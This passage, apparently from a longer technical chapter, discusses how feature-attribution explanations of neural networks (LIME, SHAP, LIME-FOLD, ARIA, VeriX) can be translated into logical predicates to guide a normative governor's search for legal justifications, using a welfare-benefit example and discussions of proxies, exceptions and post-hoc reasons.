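The language model's reason for refusing the claimant 40 miles away needed little translation because it was already in the rule's terms. Most explanations need more work because a network processes pixels, tokens and numbers, whereas norms contain terms such as "spouse", "harm" and "consent". If an explanation shows only that the 64th input was 74 and scored highly, a prover can't connect it with a duty to pay until someone supplies a predicate and states when it holds.

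### From columns to predicates

The welfare data is an easy case because its columns have names, but the translator still has to set thresholds, which the scores don't supply. *Cutpurse* (2026), a study of attackers who copy a model by querying it and its explanations, points out that a SHAP score doesn't show where along a feature the decision changes, while LIME attaches its scores to intervals. But the edges of those intervals depend on how LIME divided the data, so the network's decision may change at a different point.

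The norm sets a threshold of 50 miles. The office can find the network's own threshold by running the network repeatedly and changing only the distance. Suppose the network starts approving out-patients' spouses at 47 miles. The translator then needs two predicates, one for "at least 50 miles" and one for "far enough for the network". With a single predicate, the governor would misdescribe either the law or the network for anyone who lives 48 miles away.

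Defining a predicate can also reveal that a column holds too little information. The "spouse" column contains only yes or no, so the translator has to take the patient, y, from the case file to write SpouseOf(x, y). If it wrote Married(x) instead, any married claimant would meet the condition, even one visiting a neighbour.

One predicate often covers several features. The five contribution columns become AtLeastFourPaid(x), and patient type and distance become RightDistance(x). The translator can add up the features' scores, provided it keeps the signs. In the hand calculation, patient type and distance each had a Shapley value of 0.25, and their sum of 0.5 is the whole effect of meeting the condition. Adding the scores is only a shortcut, because with more features the sum may differ from the score the pair would get as a single feature.

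Facts that a program extracts from letters or images may be wrong. If each of the claimant's ten facts is 95 per cent likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. A prover that treats every fact as certain would produce the same derivation whether or not all ten are right.

Uncertain exceptions are more dangerous. Suppose a program reads a letter and estimates a 70 per cent chance that the hospital already pays the claimant's fares, but discards any fact below 80 per cent. The governor treats an exception it can't derive as absent, so it would approve a payment that is probably forbidden. The translator should mark such a fact as unknown and send the claim to a clerk.

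Some features have no matching predicate. If one of the 52 noise features had the highest score, the translator might drop it because no norm mentions it, and the governor's derivation would then omit the most important finding in the explanation. The translator should therefore store unmatched features and their scores next to the derivation.

### One act under several descriptions

The model's decision needs translating too. Jahn and colleagues, who designed GRACE, cite the philosopher Donald Davidson's point that one act can have many descriptions, such as "moving one's finger", "pulling the trigger" or "committing murder". Norms mostly apply to higher-level descriptions. There are reasons to respect someone's privacy, for example, but none to generate a particular sequence of tokens.

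GRACE therefore distinguishes a primitive action, such as dialling a number, from a macro action, which is a whole course of actions and their effects. A macro action type is a formula that is true or false of such a course, for example "report the risk of harm". The notation

a ⊨ₛ φ

means that action a, performed in situation s, accords with type φ. Whether a call counts as reporting a risk, for instance, may depend on what happens after someone answers.

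GRACE translates observations similarly. Its rules contain variables, as in D(X) → protect X, where D(X) means X is privacy-sensitive data. In the therapist example, the moral module has to infer that the park is the patient's location and that this location is sensitive. It must also extract the foreseeable harm from the same message, or the reporting rule never applies.

An ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines terms and the relations between them, can store many of these inferences, for instance that a location is personal data. A legal ontology can also include constitutive norms, which state what counts as what for the purposes of other norms. Alcaraz describes an earlier system that uses constitutive norms to infer from a situation's labels whether an agent has committed a violation. An ethical ontology does the same for values. For example, a governor can use Lomfeld's four values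 and eight principles to classify a shutdown as a matter of health security.

Ontology entries can be as contestable as the norms. Whether a partner of thirty years counts as a spouse is a legal question, and encoding an answer in the ontology decides the claim before the governor starts searching. The governor should list such entries among the premises of its derivation so that a claimant or a court can dispute them.

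The choice of description also determines which norms the governor applies. One could describe a refusal of this partner's claim as applying the relationship condition, saving public money, or treating an unmarried couple worse than a married one. If the translator supplies only the first description, the governor may find a justification without checking the refusal against a norm against discrimination.

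### When a postcode becomes a distance

A proxy is a feature that stands in for something else, often something a model should not use. Suppose the welfare data also contained postcodes, and a norm allowed the office to demand proof of address from anyone within five miles of the 50-mile limit. A network selects the claimants for these checks, and the postcode gets the highest score in the explanation.

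A postcode largely determines how far someone lives from the hospital, so the translator could reasonably turn it into NearLimit(x). The governor would then find a permission for every check. But postcodes also correlate with income and ethnic background. If clerks checked people from one poor district more often in the past, the network may have learned to select people from that district and ignore others who live just as close to the limit. The checks would then discriminate against the district, even though every derivation was valid and every fact in it was true.

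The office can test the translation by replacing the postcode with another at the same distance from the hospital. If the network no longer selects the claimant, it was not relying on distance alone. The translator should also record which feature each predicate came from, so that an auditor can find every derivation that started from a postcode. Deleting the postcode column might not help, because a network can often reconstruct the information it held from other columns.

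### LIME-FOLD: from explanations to rules

In the examples so far, people write the predicates and the governor's designers write the rules. Shakerin and Gupta's LIME-FOLD automates part of the first task and learns rules that describe a model. It belongs to inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide numerical features into intervals and turn each category into a yes/no feature.
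2. Train an accurate model and record its decision on every case. The examples carry the model's decisions as their labels.
3. Run LIME on every case and keep only the features it highlights, such as three of a heart patient's 13.
4. Write those features as logical facts. If patient 135 has a blood pressure of 130, which lies in the third of five intervals, the fact is blood_pressure(135, 2), because the numbering starts at zero.
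5. Pass the facts to FOLD, a program that learns default rules with exceptions.

FOLD starts from a rule that covers everything and adds the condition with the highest information gain:

gain = t · [log₂(p₁ / (p₁ + n₁)) − log₂(p₀ / (p₀ + n₀))]

Here p₀ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples the rule covers before the addition, p₁ and n₁ are the numbers afterwards, and t is the number of positive examples it covers both before and after. In Shakerin and Gupta's small example, two birds fly, and a penguin and a cat do not. The rule "everything flies" covers two positive and two negative examples. Adding "is a bird" excludes only the cat, for a gain of 2 × [log₂(2/3) − log₂(1/2)], or about 0.83.

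The penguin remains, and no further condition improves the rule. FOLD then swaps the positive and negative examples and learns what singles out the penguin:

flies(X) ← bird(X), not abnormal(X)

abnormal(X) ← penguin(X)

The same procedure can learn exceptions to exceptions. LIME-FOLD keeps features with negative LIME scores because they count against a decision, which makes them natural candidates for exceptions.

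On heart-disease data, one of the learned rules treats chest pain without the usual symptoms as a sign of disease unless the patient has no narrowed major vessels. The rule has the same form as a norm with an exception, but its facts cover only the features LIME highlights for each patient. If LIME does not highlight a patient's vessels, the exception cannot apply even if the vessels are clear. A governor that loaded these facts as a description of the patient would treat a condition as false when it only did not matter to the model.

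### Results on ten datasets

Shakerin and Gupta compared LIME-FOLD with Aleph, an older rule learner that does not learn exceptions. They also ran Aleph on the facts that LIME had selected. Their main measure was F1, which balances precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of positive cases that the rules find):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

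The table shows the averages for all ten datasets and the results for five of them.

| Dataset | Aleph: F1 | Aleph with LIME: F1 | FOLD with LIME: F1 | Aleph: seconds | FOLD with LIME: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 1,680 | 15 |
| Breast cancer | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 83 | 7.8 |
| Kidney disease | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 24 | 0.6 |
| Autism | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 480 | 10.8 |
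| Heart disease | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 277 | 18.6 |
| Average of all ten | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 486 | 7.4 |

FOLD with LIME has the best average, but there is no column for FOLD without LIME, so the gain can't be credited to LIME alone. Only Aleph has columns both with and without LIME, and their reported averages are the same, although the individual scores average 0.80 and 0.81. Aleph with LIME and FOLD with LIME differ in the rule learner, and nearly half of the gap between their averages comes from the autism data.

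Even the comparison between Aleph with and without LIME is not quite fair. Shakerin and Gupta describe transforming each dataset before splitting it for testing. If so, the test cases for Aleph with LIME were labeled with the model's decisions and contained only the features that LIME had highlighted, while plain Aleph had to predict the original labels from the original data.

*Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models* (Shakerin, 2019) states that LIME-FOLD is also significantly more accurate and concise than FOLD alone, but gives no table for that comparison. On census data about who earns more than $50,000, LIME-FOLD produced six rules, compared with nearly 130 from Aleph.

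*A Clustering and Demotion Based Algorithm for Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (Wang, Shakerin and Gupta, 2021) reports an average F1 of 0.81 for FOLD without LIME on nine of the ten datasets. LIME-FOLD had earlier averaged 0.89 on the same nine. FOLD-R, a version of FOLD that handles numbers directly and uses no explanations, reached 0.88. The two papers used different encodings and software, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the results suggest that better handling of numbers can improve F1 about as much as LIME does.

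The running times are also uncertain, because Shakerin and Gupta do not state whether they include LIME's own computation. If each explanation took a tenth of a second, explaining the 699 breast-cancer cases would alone take about 70 seconds, but the reported time is 7.8 seconds. Aleph's times are uncertain too, since in a paper by the same researchers a year later, it took 28 seconds on the heart data instead of 277, with the same accuracy.

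### SHAP-FOLD, SHAP-FOIL and rules without a black box

In that later paper, *Induction of Non-Monotonic Rules From Statistical Learning Models Using High-Utility Itemset Mining*, Shakerin and Gupta (2019) replace LIME with SHAP. Their new program, SHAP-FOLD, applies a technique that retailers use to find profitable combinations of goods. It treats each case as a shopping basket, the case's feature values as the goods, and their SHAP scores as the profits. The combination with the highest total becomes the main part of a rule, and the program then learns exceptions as FOLD does. From a model that rates cars, SHAP-FOLD learned that a car is acceptable if its safety is high, unless it seats only two or is expensive to maintain.

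SHAP-FOLD averaged an F1 of 0.90 on nine datasets, compared with 0.82 for Aleph. On a chess endgame, both scored 0.95, but SHAP-FOLD produced three rules in eight seconds, while Aleph produced 283 rules in 836 seconds. Wang and colleagues warn that SHAP-FOLD may not scale well, because computing Shapley values and finding the best combinations are hard problems in general.

*White-box Induction From SVM Models* (Shakerin and Gupta, 2020) introduces SHAP-FOIL, which makes more use of the model's internals. A support vector machine (SVM) classifies a new case by comparing it with a few influential training cases, called support vectors. SHAP-FOIL assigns every case to its most similar support vector and picks the support vector with the most cases. It then builds a rule from that vector's features, in order of their SHAP scores. If the rule is accurate enough, SHAP-FOIL keeps it, removes the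 cases it covers, and moves on to another support vector.

SHAP-FOIL sets numerical thresholds as it learns rules, using the lowest and highest values among the cases assigned to the vector. One of its heart-disease rules applies only to patients aged 35 to 52, because those happened to be the lowest and highest ages in one group. For the welfare benefit, the same method might produce a pension age of "61 to 97", which describes past claimants but is useless as a statement of the law.

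On eight datasets, the SVMs had an average F1 of 0.93, SHAP-FOIL 0.90 and Aleph 0.81. Shakerin and Gupta treat a high F1 as evidence of fidelity to the SVM, but it is a poor measure of fidelity because rules can predict well without matching the SVM's decisions. On the heart disease data, the rules were 90 per cent accurate and the SVM only 80, so if both ran on the same test cases, they must have disagreed on at least a tenth of them. Measuring fidelity would require comparing the rules' decisions with the SVM's, case by case.

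Later programs in this family often do without a black box. *FOLD-R++* (2021) learns default rules directly from mixed data and uses them as the model. *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (2025) combines such rules with other classifiers. *HyDI* (2026) also learns its rules from the data but uses them alongside a neural network. When a rule makes the prediction, it is also the explanation, but it doesn't explain how the neural network works.

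Other researchers still extract rules from networks. *NeuroRule* (2026) extracts them because LIME and SHAP explain one case at a time, whereas a hospital needs lasting rules it can audit for all its patients. An office that wants to govern an existing network needs to extract rules from it.

### ARIA: learning arguments from decisions

Alcaraz's thesis presents ARIA, a program that starts from a record of situations and whether a black box took a particular action in each. It needs neither LIME nor SHAP. ARIA turns every feature value, such as "safety = high", into an argument. A target argument, τ, represents the action, and another argument, λ, attacks τ. Any argument that attacks λ therefore supports the action.

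ARIA begins with τ alone and adds one attack at a time, looking for the graph with the lowest value of

h = number of wrong predictions + (number of attacks) / (number of possible arguments)²

The second term is small, so it only decides between graphs with the same number of errors. To explain one decision, ARIA removes the arguments that don't apply to the case and works out which of the others survive, much as the judge in π-NoCCHIO does.

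A graph of this kind can express the benefit's distance condition. In this illustrative version, "out-patient" and "in-patient" both attack λ, "under 50 miles" attacks "out-patient", and "50 miles or more" attacks "in-patient". For the 84-year-old, only "out-patient" and "50 miles or more" apply. Nothing attacks "out-patient", so it defeats λ, and τ survives. If she lived 40 miles away, "under 50 miles" would defeat "out-patient", λ would survive, and τ would fall. The graph captures the match between the two features, which separate scores for each feature could not. However, ARIA might not find this graph, because its search abandons additions that don't affect correctness. If half of the cases match, the first two attacks leave the number of errors unchanged.

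As with LIME, intervals can hide a legal threshold. Alcaraz's experiments divided numbers into six intervals. On a scale from £0 to £10,000, the interval edge nearest the £3,000 limit would be £3,333. Alcaraz recommends that experts define meaningful values instead.

ARIA's average accuracy on six standard datasets was 91.5 per cent, compared with 89.5 for an SVM. The lead comes entirely from one heart-disease dataset, where ARIA scored 79.3 per cent and the SVM 57.8. On the other five, the SVM was ahead by about two points on average. These tests measure how accurately ARIA predicts diagnoses, votes and types of wine, not how closely its predictions match those of a black box.

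Alcaraz also used data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. ARIA's graph predicted 98.4 per cent of the test choices correctly. In one scenario, the car can spare either two people crossing legally or five crossing illegally. The graph predicts that the two will be spared, because they are crossing legally and the number of children is the same on both sides. A variant of ARIA in which arguments can also support each other gave legality as the only reason.

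### Rules that describe and norms that bind

The Moral Machine graph records people's choices and predicts them well, but its accuracy doesn't show that a car is permitted to kill five people to spare two. Alcaraz notes that ARIA can also produce a justification for a black box's wrong decisions, as long as the graph gives the same output. This is not a justification in Benzmüller and Lomfeld's sense, because the derivation uses no norm.

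Rules and norms can have identical wording. SHAP-FOLD's rule about safe cars, for example, could also be a company's purchasing policy. But if the model accepts a car that the rule excludes, the rule is inaccurate and someone should correct it, whereas a buyer who accepts a car that the policy excludes has done something wrong.

Learned rules, like sufficient sets, should therefore have only NetworkApproves(x) as their conclusion. A solver could then search for a claimant who qualifies for approval under the learned rules but is not entitled to payment under the norms. Since learned rules only approximate the network, the office would have to run the network on that claimant to confirm the fault.

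Alcaraz's plan for ARIA deliberately crosses this line. Together with a method for detecting norms, ARIA is meant to supply the exceptions that π-NoCCHIO's avatars argue about. ARIA learns from records of what people did, which may differ from what they were allowed to do. If taxi drivers in the records often stopped illegally on the road, ARIA could learn an exception for taxis that no law contains, and the judge would no longer count those stops as violations.

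## Using feature scores to order and narrow the search

Once the translator has turned features into facts, the governor can use the features' scores to order the facts, trying high-scoring ones first, or to discard low-scoring ones. With ordering, the search can still find every justification if it has time to finish. Discarding facts makes the search smaller, but it may remove a fact that the justification needs, or one that would defeat it. Benzmüller and Lomfeld want explanations to provide "guidance" to the search, which could mean either ordering or discarding.

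### Counting checks for the claimant

For the 84-year-old's claim under the six conditions, with no exceptions, the governor starts with all 64 facts and removes them one at a time, checking each time whether the duty to pay still follows. This leaves the ten facts that justify the payment. It takes 64 checks in any order, because every fact needs its own check.

Suppose an explanation supplies a shortlist of the twelve relevant facts. One check establishes that the shortlist is enough, and twelve more prune it to ten, for a total of 13. But if the network ignores patient type and distance, a faithful explanation will leave them out. The first check then fails because nothing on the shortlist shows that the claimant meets the distance condition. The governor must return to the full 64 facts and needs 65 checks in all.

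A bad shortlist therefore costs one check, while a good one saves 51. If p is the probability that the shortlist contains everything the derivation needs, the expected number of checks is

13p + 65(1 − p) = 65 − 52p

This is below 64 whenever p is greater than 1/52, or about 2 per cent. Even a poor explanation is therefore worth trying if it requires no extra computation, as long as the rules have no exceptions and a full search is available as a fallback.

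The governor could also keep all the facts and use the scores only to order them. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a batch search of this kind for VeriX+. The search orders the features from least to most important and tries to remove half of them at once. If the decision still holds, it removes the whole batch; otherwise, it splits the batch and tries again. The last row shows the counts for this method on the claimant's facts.

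| Search | Checks if patient type and distance score highly | Checks if they have the two lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| One fact at a time | 64 | 64 |
| Shortlist, with a full search in reserve | 13 | 65 |
| Batches in order of score | 22 | 30 |

The batch counts assume that eight of the ten facts the derivation needs rank highest, and that the other two, gender and the missed contribution, rank just above the noise features. All three searches end with the same ten facts. Searching in batches never does as well as using a perfect shortlist, but it needs only eight extra checks when the scores are misleading.

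The governor has to check each batch as a whole because two features may each be irrelevant alone and still be critical together, as *FAME* states in a general proposition. Contributions are an example when a claimant has paid all five. Keeping facts is safer because if removing a single fact from the complete file breaks the derivation, every justification from that file needs that fact. The governor can therefore test all the facts in parallel and keep each one whose removal breaks the derivation.

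However, the comparison with 64 checks overstates the benefit of the explanation. A governor that works backwards from the payment norm considers only the twelve facts that the norms mention, and it prunes those in twelve checks without any scores. Scores could help more with choosing between norms. Suppose 100 provisions might each support a payment and only one fits the case. In random order, the governor needs 50.5 attempts on average to find the right one. If it ranks the provisions by the average score of the features they mention, and the right one comes third, it needs three attempts. But if none of them fits, it has to try all 100 whatever the order, so the scores save no attempts on the claims that it ought to block.

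Computing the scores also takes time. If an explanation takes three seconds and saves 51 checks, the governor recovers that time only if each check takes at least about 60 milliseconds. The provers that Benzmüller and colleagues used found a contradiction among six premises within a few milliseconds. For a scheme this small, the explanation would probably take more time than it saved.

### What a failed shortlist reveals

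A failed first check is still useful. The norms require patient type and distance, but the explanation indicates that the network approved the claim without relying on them. The network may not use the distance condition, or the scores may be misleading, as they can be for features that matter only in combination.

The office can investigate by changing "out-patient" to "in-patient" and running the network again, so it should keep a record of failed shortlists, even when the full search later finds a justification and the claimant gets her money. A shortlist that passes is much weaker evidence that the network is sound, because a network can use the right features in the wrong way.

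### Why a missing exception gives no warning

Suppose the office adds a 65th column for the invented travel exception, recording whether the hospital pays the claimant's fares, and the network never learns to use the column. Its score is then close to zero, so the shortlist omits the fact, even though this claimant's file records that the hospital pays.

The shortlist of twelve facts passes the first check. The governor prunes it to the same ten facts as before and reports a justification after 13 checks. Nothing in the search indicates a problem, but the full record defeats the justification because the norms forbid the payment. The governor looks beyond a shortlist only when the search fails, as it does when a condition is missing, so it stops if the shortlist lacks an exception and the search succeeds.

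A model can ignore an exception and still be very accurate, as the Dutch rules on compensation for damage illustrate. One of the five conditions in the encoding by Steging and colleagues is

vun ∨ (vst ∧ ¬jus) ∨ (vrt ∧ ¬jus)

Here vst stands for the breach of a statutory duty, vrt for the violation of a right, and vun for a breach of unwritten standards of conduct. The exception, jus, is a ground of justification, such as an emergency. It excuses the breach of a statutory duty or the violation of a right, but not a breach of unwritten standards.

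The complete rules impose a duty to repair the damage in 112 of the 1,024 possible cases. A model that ignored jus but otherwise applied the rules perfectly would be right in 996 cases, or 97 per cent. However, it would predict a duty in 140 cases and be wrong in 28 of them, or one in five. Its overall accuracy would give little reason to suspect that it had missed an exception.

How designers encode an exception determines whether the governor detects its omission from a shortlist. Steging's formula requires the fact ¬jus, so for someone who has only breached a statutory duty, a shortlist without that fact fails the first check. If the encoding treats every unrecorded exception as absent, the same shortlist passes. Requiring proof that no exception applies would therefore expose these omissions. But in a legal code with hundreds of exceptions, nearly every shortlist would fail, because a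 model is unlikely to have used the absence of hundreds of rare circumstances.

A governor that assumes unrecorded exceptions don't apply needs a final check that ignores the feature scores. For every norm in the derivation, and every competing norm that could forbid the payment, it should look up each exception, and each exception to that exception, in the complete case file. The file must include facts that were never inputs to the network. Claims with missing entries should go to a clerk.

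This check can add little work because the encoded norms already list the exceptions. The governor has to look up only the facts that could defeat its derivation, which may be far fewer than the facts in the file. In the travel example there is one such fact, so a safe search takes 14 checks instead of 13. If the exception applies, the search should continue, since another norm may still support the payment.

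### Experiments on the order of features

The closest measurements come from programs that search for sufficient sets in images. These programs use the governor's deletion procedure, with a neural network in place of the norms. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* tested three deletion orders on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, using its method of merging neurons.

| Order of pixels | Pixels in the explanation | Seconds |
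|---|---|---|
| Plain order | 231 ± 161 | 98.1 ± 46.4 |
| By Shapley value | 176 ± 150 | 93.1 ± 45.4 |
| By sensitivity | 153 ± 136 | 90.3 ± 44.5 |

Sensitivity is the score from altering one pixel at a time. It did better than Shapley values on both explanation size and running time. Compared with plain order, it made the explanations a third smaller but saved only 8 per cent of the time. The small time saving is unsurprising because the program has to test every pixel whatever the order.

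The spreads are much larger than the differences between the orders. Much of that spread probably comes from differences between images, and the paper does not compare the orders image by image, so the saving of a few seconds may not be reliable. The paper is also inconsistent about which pixels to test first. One appendix describes starting with the least sensitive, which makes sense if the aim is to remove as many pixels as possible, while another mentions descending order of sensitivity.

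In the original VeriX experiments, Wu and colleagues compared ordering pixels by sensitivity with ordering them randomly. The sensitivity order gave smaller explanations, with 181 pixels instead of 294 for digits and 357 instead of 384 for traffic signs. The runs took slightly longer, at 175 seconds instead of 157 for digits and 854 instead of 814 for signs. The researchers also tried 100 random orders for each of ten digits, and the sensitivity order almost always gave a smaller explanation. These results support Benzmüller and Lomfeld's expectation of an "easier" search only if "easier" means a shorter result rather than a faster search.

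Later experiments with VeriX+ help explain when a good order saves time. Wu and colleagues ranked pixels by a guaranteed lower limit on the network's confidence in its decision when each pixel varies. The table gives the results for one traffic-sign network.

| Order of pixels | Size of explanation | One pixel at a time | In batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sensitivity order | 569 pixels | 1,313 seconds | 394 seconds |
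| New order | 356 pixels | 1,431 seconds | 251 seconds |

The new order made this search slower when pixels were checked one at a time, but cut the time by 36 per cent when they were checked in batches. Across the six networks tested, it sped up the batch search on all six, by between 4 and 36 per cent, but sped up the one-at-a-time search on only four. A good order puts the irrelevant pixels next to each other, so one check can remove a whole batch. If a governor prunes facts one by one, its scores therefore probably won't save much time.

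### Does ordering require the answer in advance?

*FAME* objects that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to show. The paper calls this a "circular dependency". Its own method frees features in groups and needs no fixed order.

The objection is less damaging than it sounds, because the order cannot make a proved explanation wrong. Even a rough guess at importance, such as VeriX's sensitivity scores, is therefore useful. *FAME* itself still describes a good order as crucial to its last step, the search for a truly minimal explanation. Doing without an order also doesn't always produce smaller sets. On the simpler of two traffic-sign networks, FAME's main stage took 5 seconds and kept 333 pixels, while VeriX+ took 56 seconds and kept 313.

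A governor's use of the scores is not circular, because the scores describe the network and the search concerns the norms. But the scores can only help if the network relied on the facts that the norms require. They will help most when the network has learned the rule, which is also when its decisions need the least supervision. If the network decides for bad reasons, its scores will lead the governor away from the relevant norms or towards irrelevant ones.

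### Premise selection in theorem proving

Mathematicians who use automatic provers face a similar problem on a much larger scale. Mathlib, the main library for the proof language Lean, contains hundreds of thousands of definitions and results, and a prover can consider only a few of them at a time. Choosing which ones to supply is called premise selection. Petrovčič, Narváez and Todorovski (2025), in *Combining Textual and Structural Information for Premise Selection in Lean*, call it "a key bottleneck". Their selector also uses the links between results, and it outperformed a text-based selector by over 25 per cent on standard retrieval measures.

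Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DAPS*, measure the quality of a selection by its recall:

recall at K = (needed premises among the top K) / (all needed premises)

On one test set, their selector reached a recall of 78.7 per cent with 16 premises, compared with 67.3 per cent for LeanHammer, a strong earlier system. With the selected premises, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a language model that writes Lean proofs, solved 54.0 per cent of competition problems within four attempts, up from 49.9 per cent.

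The gain in proofs was modest, even with a good selector. When a search has limited time or attempts, a poor selector could waste them, and the governor may then miss a justification it would otherwise have found.

A recall of 79 per cent is also less useful than it sounds, because a derivation fails if any premise is missing. *LeanSearch v2* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which a list succeeds only if it covers every group of premises in a known route to the proof. On this test, its reasoning-based search did better with five premises than the strongest premise-selection system did with any list length tested, up to 50. Improving the ranking may therefore help more than lengthening the shortlist.

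Chen and colleagues attribute the weaknesses of earlier selectors partly to two problems that could easily affect feature scores too. The selectors favour popular results over rare ones, and they rank each result in isolation, ignoring which ones work together. In a governor, the rare items would be exceptions, and patient type and distance only work as a pair. DAPS addresses both problems by using the links between results. A governor could similarly bring in every condition and exception of a norm as soon as it considers that norm, whatever their scores.

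Some tests of provers leave out premise selection. *Hammering with Vampire in Lean* (Bodingbauer and Kovács, 2026) gives every tool the premises from the original human proof. This is a fair way to compare provers, but the paper notes that it does not measure how well they find premises in the full library. An experiment that gave a governor the twelve relevant facts would have the same limitation, because it would measure the benefit of a perfect explanation, which no office can count on having.

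### A search that uses benefit rules

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) come closer to the welfare example in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*. They studied a neural network that flags households for review of possible payment errors in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the main American food benefit. They used the federal eligibility regulation to model how the network's inputs depend on each other.

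Their program then searched for the causes of each flag. A cause here is a smallest set of inputs whose change would alter the prediction, if necessary with some other inputs held at their actual values. The program examines combinations in groups and discards a group once it proves that no combination in it can change the prediction. The median search took 4.6 seconds, compared with 43.2 seconds for trying every combination.

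The regulation does not explain this difference in speed, because both searches used the same model of the inputs, but it did affect what the program found. When the researchers treated the inputs as independent, the median number of causes rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9 per cent of the causes were spurious according to the model built from the regulation. The case study has results for only eleven households.

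The program loses nothing by discarding combinations because it first proves that they are safe to discard. A low feature score doesn't prove this, but the governor can safely discard a fact such as a noise feature because no norm, definition or exception in the encoding mentions it.

None of these studies measures how much feature scores shorten a search for a justification in encoded norms. Benzmüller and Lomfeld want to use explanations of a network to search the rules, but Strobel and colleagues do the reverse. Their rules help explain the network. The other experiments search for sets of pixels or mathematical premises, and LIME-FOLD's run times are for learning rules from a model's decisions.

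## Judging whether the result justifies the decision

Finding a derivation quickly is of little use if it doesn't justify the network's decision. The network approved the 84-year-old's claim because certain numbers pushed its output over a threshold. The governor's derivation shows that she meets six conditions, so the office must pay her. Those conditions are reasons for the approval, but they may have little to do with the numbers that caused it.

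Philosophers draw a similar distinction for people, between motivating reasons, which explain an action, and normative reasons, which count in favour of it by some standard. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes a man who suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because the blood service will test it and tell him the result, which saves him a trip to the doctor. This motivating reason explains the donation but does not justify it. By moral standards he should have gone to the doctor, because his donation could put other people at risk.

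### Reasons found after the decision

Benzmüller and Lomfeld base their proposal on what they call a social reasoning model. They argue that moral conventions and legal systems can ignore a person's original motive if the action and the reasons given for it both meet the prevailing standards. Giving reasons is still essential because it keeps a moral or legal order coherent in a society with many competing values. They conclude that a black box need not be transparent as long as the system produces acceptable reasons. A second neural network could supply these reasons, and its opacity would matter less if they consistently met the standards.

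Babic and colleagues defend a similar view with an analogy from American courts. An appeals judge usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and checks whether the legal reasons in its opinion are sound. The appeals judge does not ask whether a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor secretly favours the police. Even the trial judge may be unable to know the true motive, and several lines of legal reasoning can support the same outcome.

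They add that even knowing the cause would not be enough. Suppose a simple, fully transparent program allocates donor organs sensibly, except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Anyone who understood this program would trust it less.

Unlike the 2020 proposal, their version would justify whole processes and patterns of outcomes as well as single decisions. In one example, an algorithm ranks 100 patients for kidneys and places 50 older white patients in poor health ahead of 50 young Black patients in good health. A governor that examined only the patient in position 57 might find a norm that supports his place, such as priority for the sickest, and miss the pattern. They also differ from the 2020 proposal in doubting that anyone should automate justification, because they consider choosing between ethical principles a human task. Benzmüller and Lomfeld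 leave that choice to regulating bodies, so this doubt applies less to the search itself.

### When a good reason hides a bad cause

Babic and colleagues admit an exception to their analogy, since an appeals judge would care about evidence that the trial judge took a bribe. They call such cases extreme, but discrimination raises the same problem because the stated reasons may not show it.

Another of their examples shows why causes still matter. During a flu outbreak, a hospital treats the sickest patients first, and a Black patient is four times as likely as a white patient to be refused. The rule may still justify the refusals if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not if the hospital is failing to recognise illness in Black patients. Someone has to find out what caused the imbalance before accepting the rule as a justification.

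Now recall the language model whose verdict on the same debt ratio changed when the application mentioned the applicant's religion. A governor could justify both of its decisions if the lending norms permit either:

P approve(x) ∧ P refuse(x)

Nothing justifies treating two applicants with identical finances differently, and a governor that checks decisions one at a time can't detect the difference in treatment.

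A lender can also mislead an applicant using only true statements. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, imagine a lender that tells a woman it would have approved her if she had earned more, spent ten more years in her job and asked for a smaller loan. It doesn't tell her that it would also have approved her if she had been a man. A governor could mislead applicants in the same way without anyone intending it, because no lending norm lists gender as a ground for refusal, so gender would never appear in a derivation.

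Some legal norms concern the cause of a decision directly. Article 22(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, forbids basing automated decisions on special categories of personal data, such as religion or health, with limited exceptions. To show that a refusal complies, the governor needs a premise like this:

¬BasedOn(refusal, religion)

This premise is a fact about the network, so the applicant's file can't supply it. The explanation then serves as evidence for part of the justification, so it must be much more reliable than if it only suggested where to search. Feature scores aren't reliable enough. A paired test that changes only the applicant's religion is better, as is a set of features that excludes religion and is proved sufficient for the decision, although neither rules out a proxy for religion.

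### Whether a model can have reasons

Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that the explanation does not contain the model's reasons, contrary to the philosopher John Zerilli and others, who think it can. If it did, the governor could check those reasons against the norms. Graff considers two families of views about what it means to explain an action by the agent's reasons.

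On causal and dispositional views, the agent's own states must explain the action, and they must include a normative attitude, roughly that something speaks in favour of acting. Graff finds it unclear how a black-box model's states could ground such an attitude. On interpretative views, the explanation must show the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. This requires a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and someone who can accurately answer questions about why the decision-maker thought the decision right. A black-box model and its explanation method meet neither condition. Graff therefore prefers to treat the output of these methods as causal explanations and warns that talk of reasons could lead users to rely on them too much.

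This is compatible with the approach of Benzmüller and Lomfeld, who use explanations to guide a search and take their reasons from the norms. But it means that if distance has a high score, the office may say that distance influenced the network, but not that the network considered distance a good reason to pay.

### People keep to the reasons they give

The comparison with human intuition has another weakness. In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) accepts that people often misreport why they acted, but argues that giving a reason commits them to it. A manager who rejects an applicant for lack of experience will face criticism for hiring someone equally inexperienced the next day. The manager therefore has an incentive to act on the stated reason in later decisions, even if it was not the real reason for the first.

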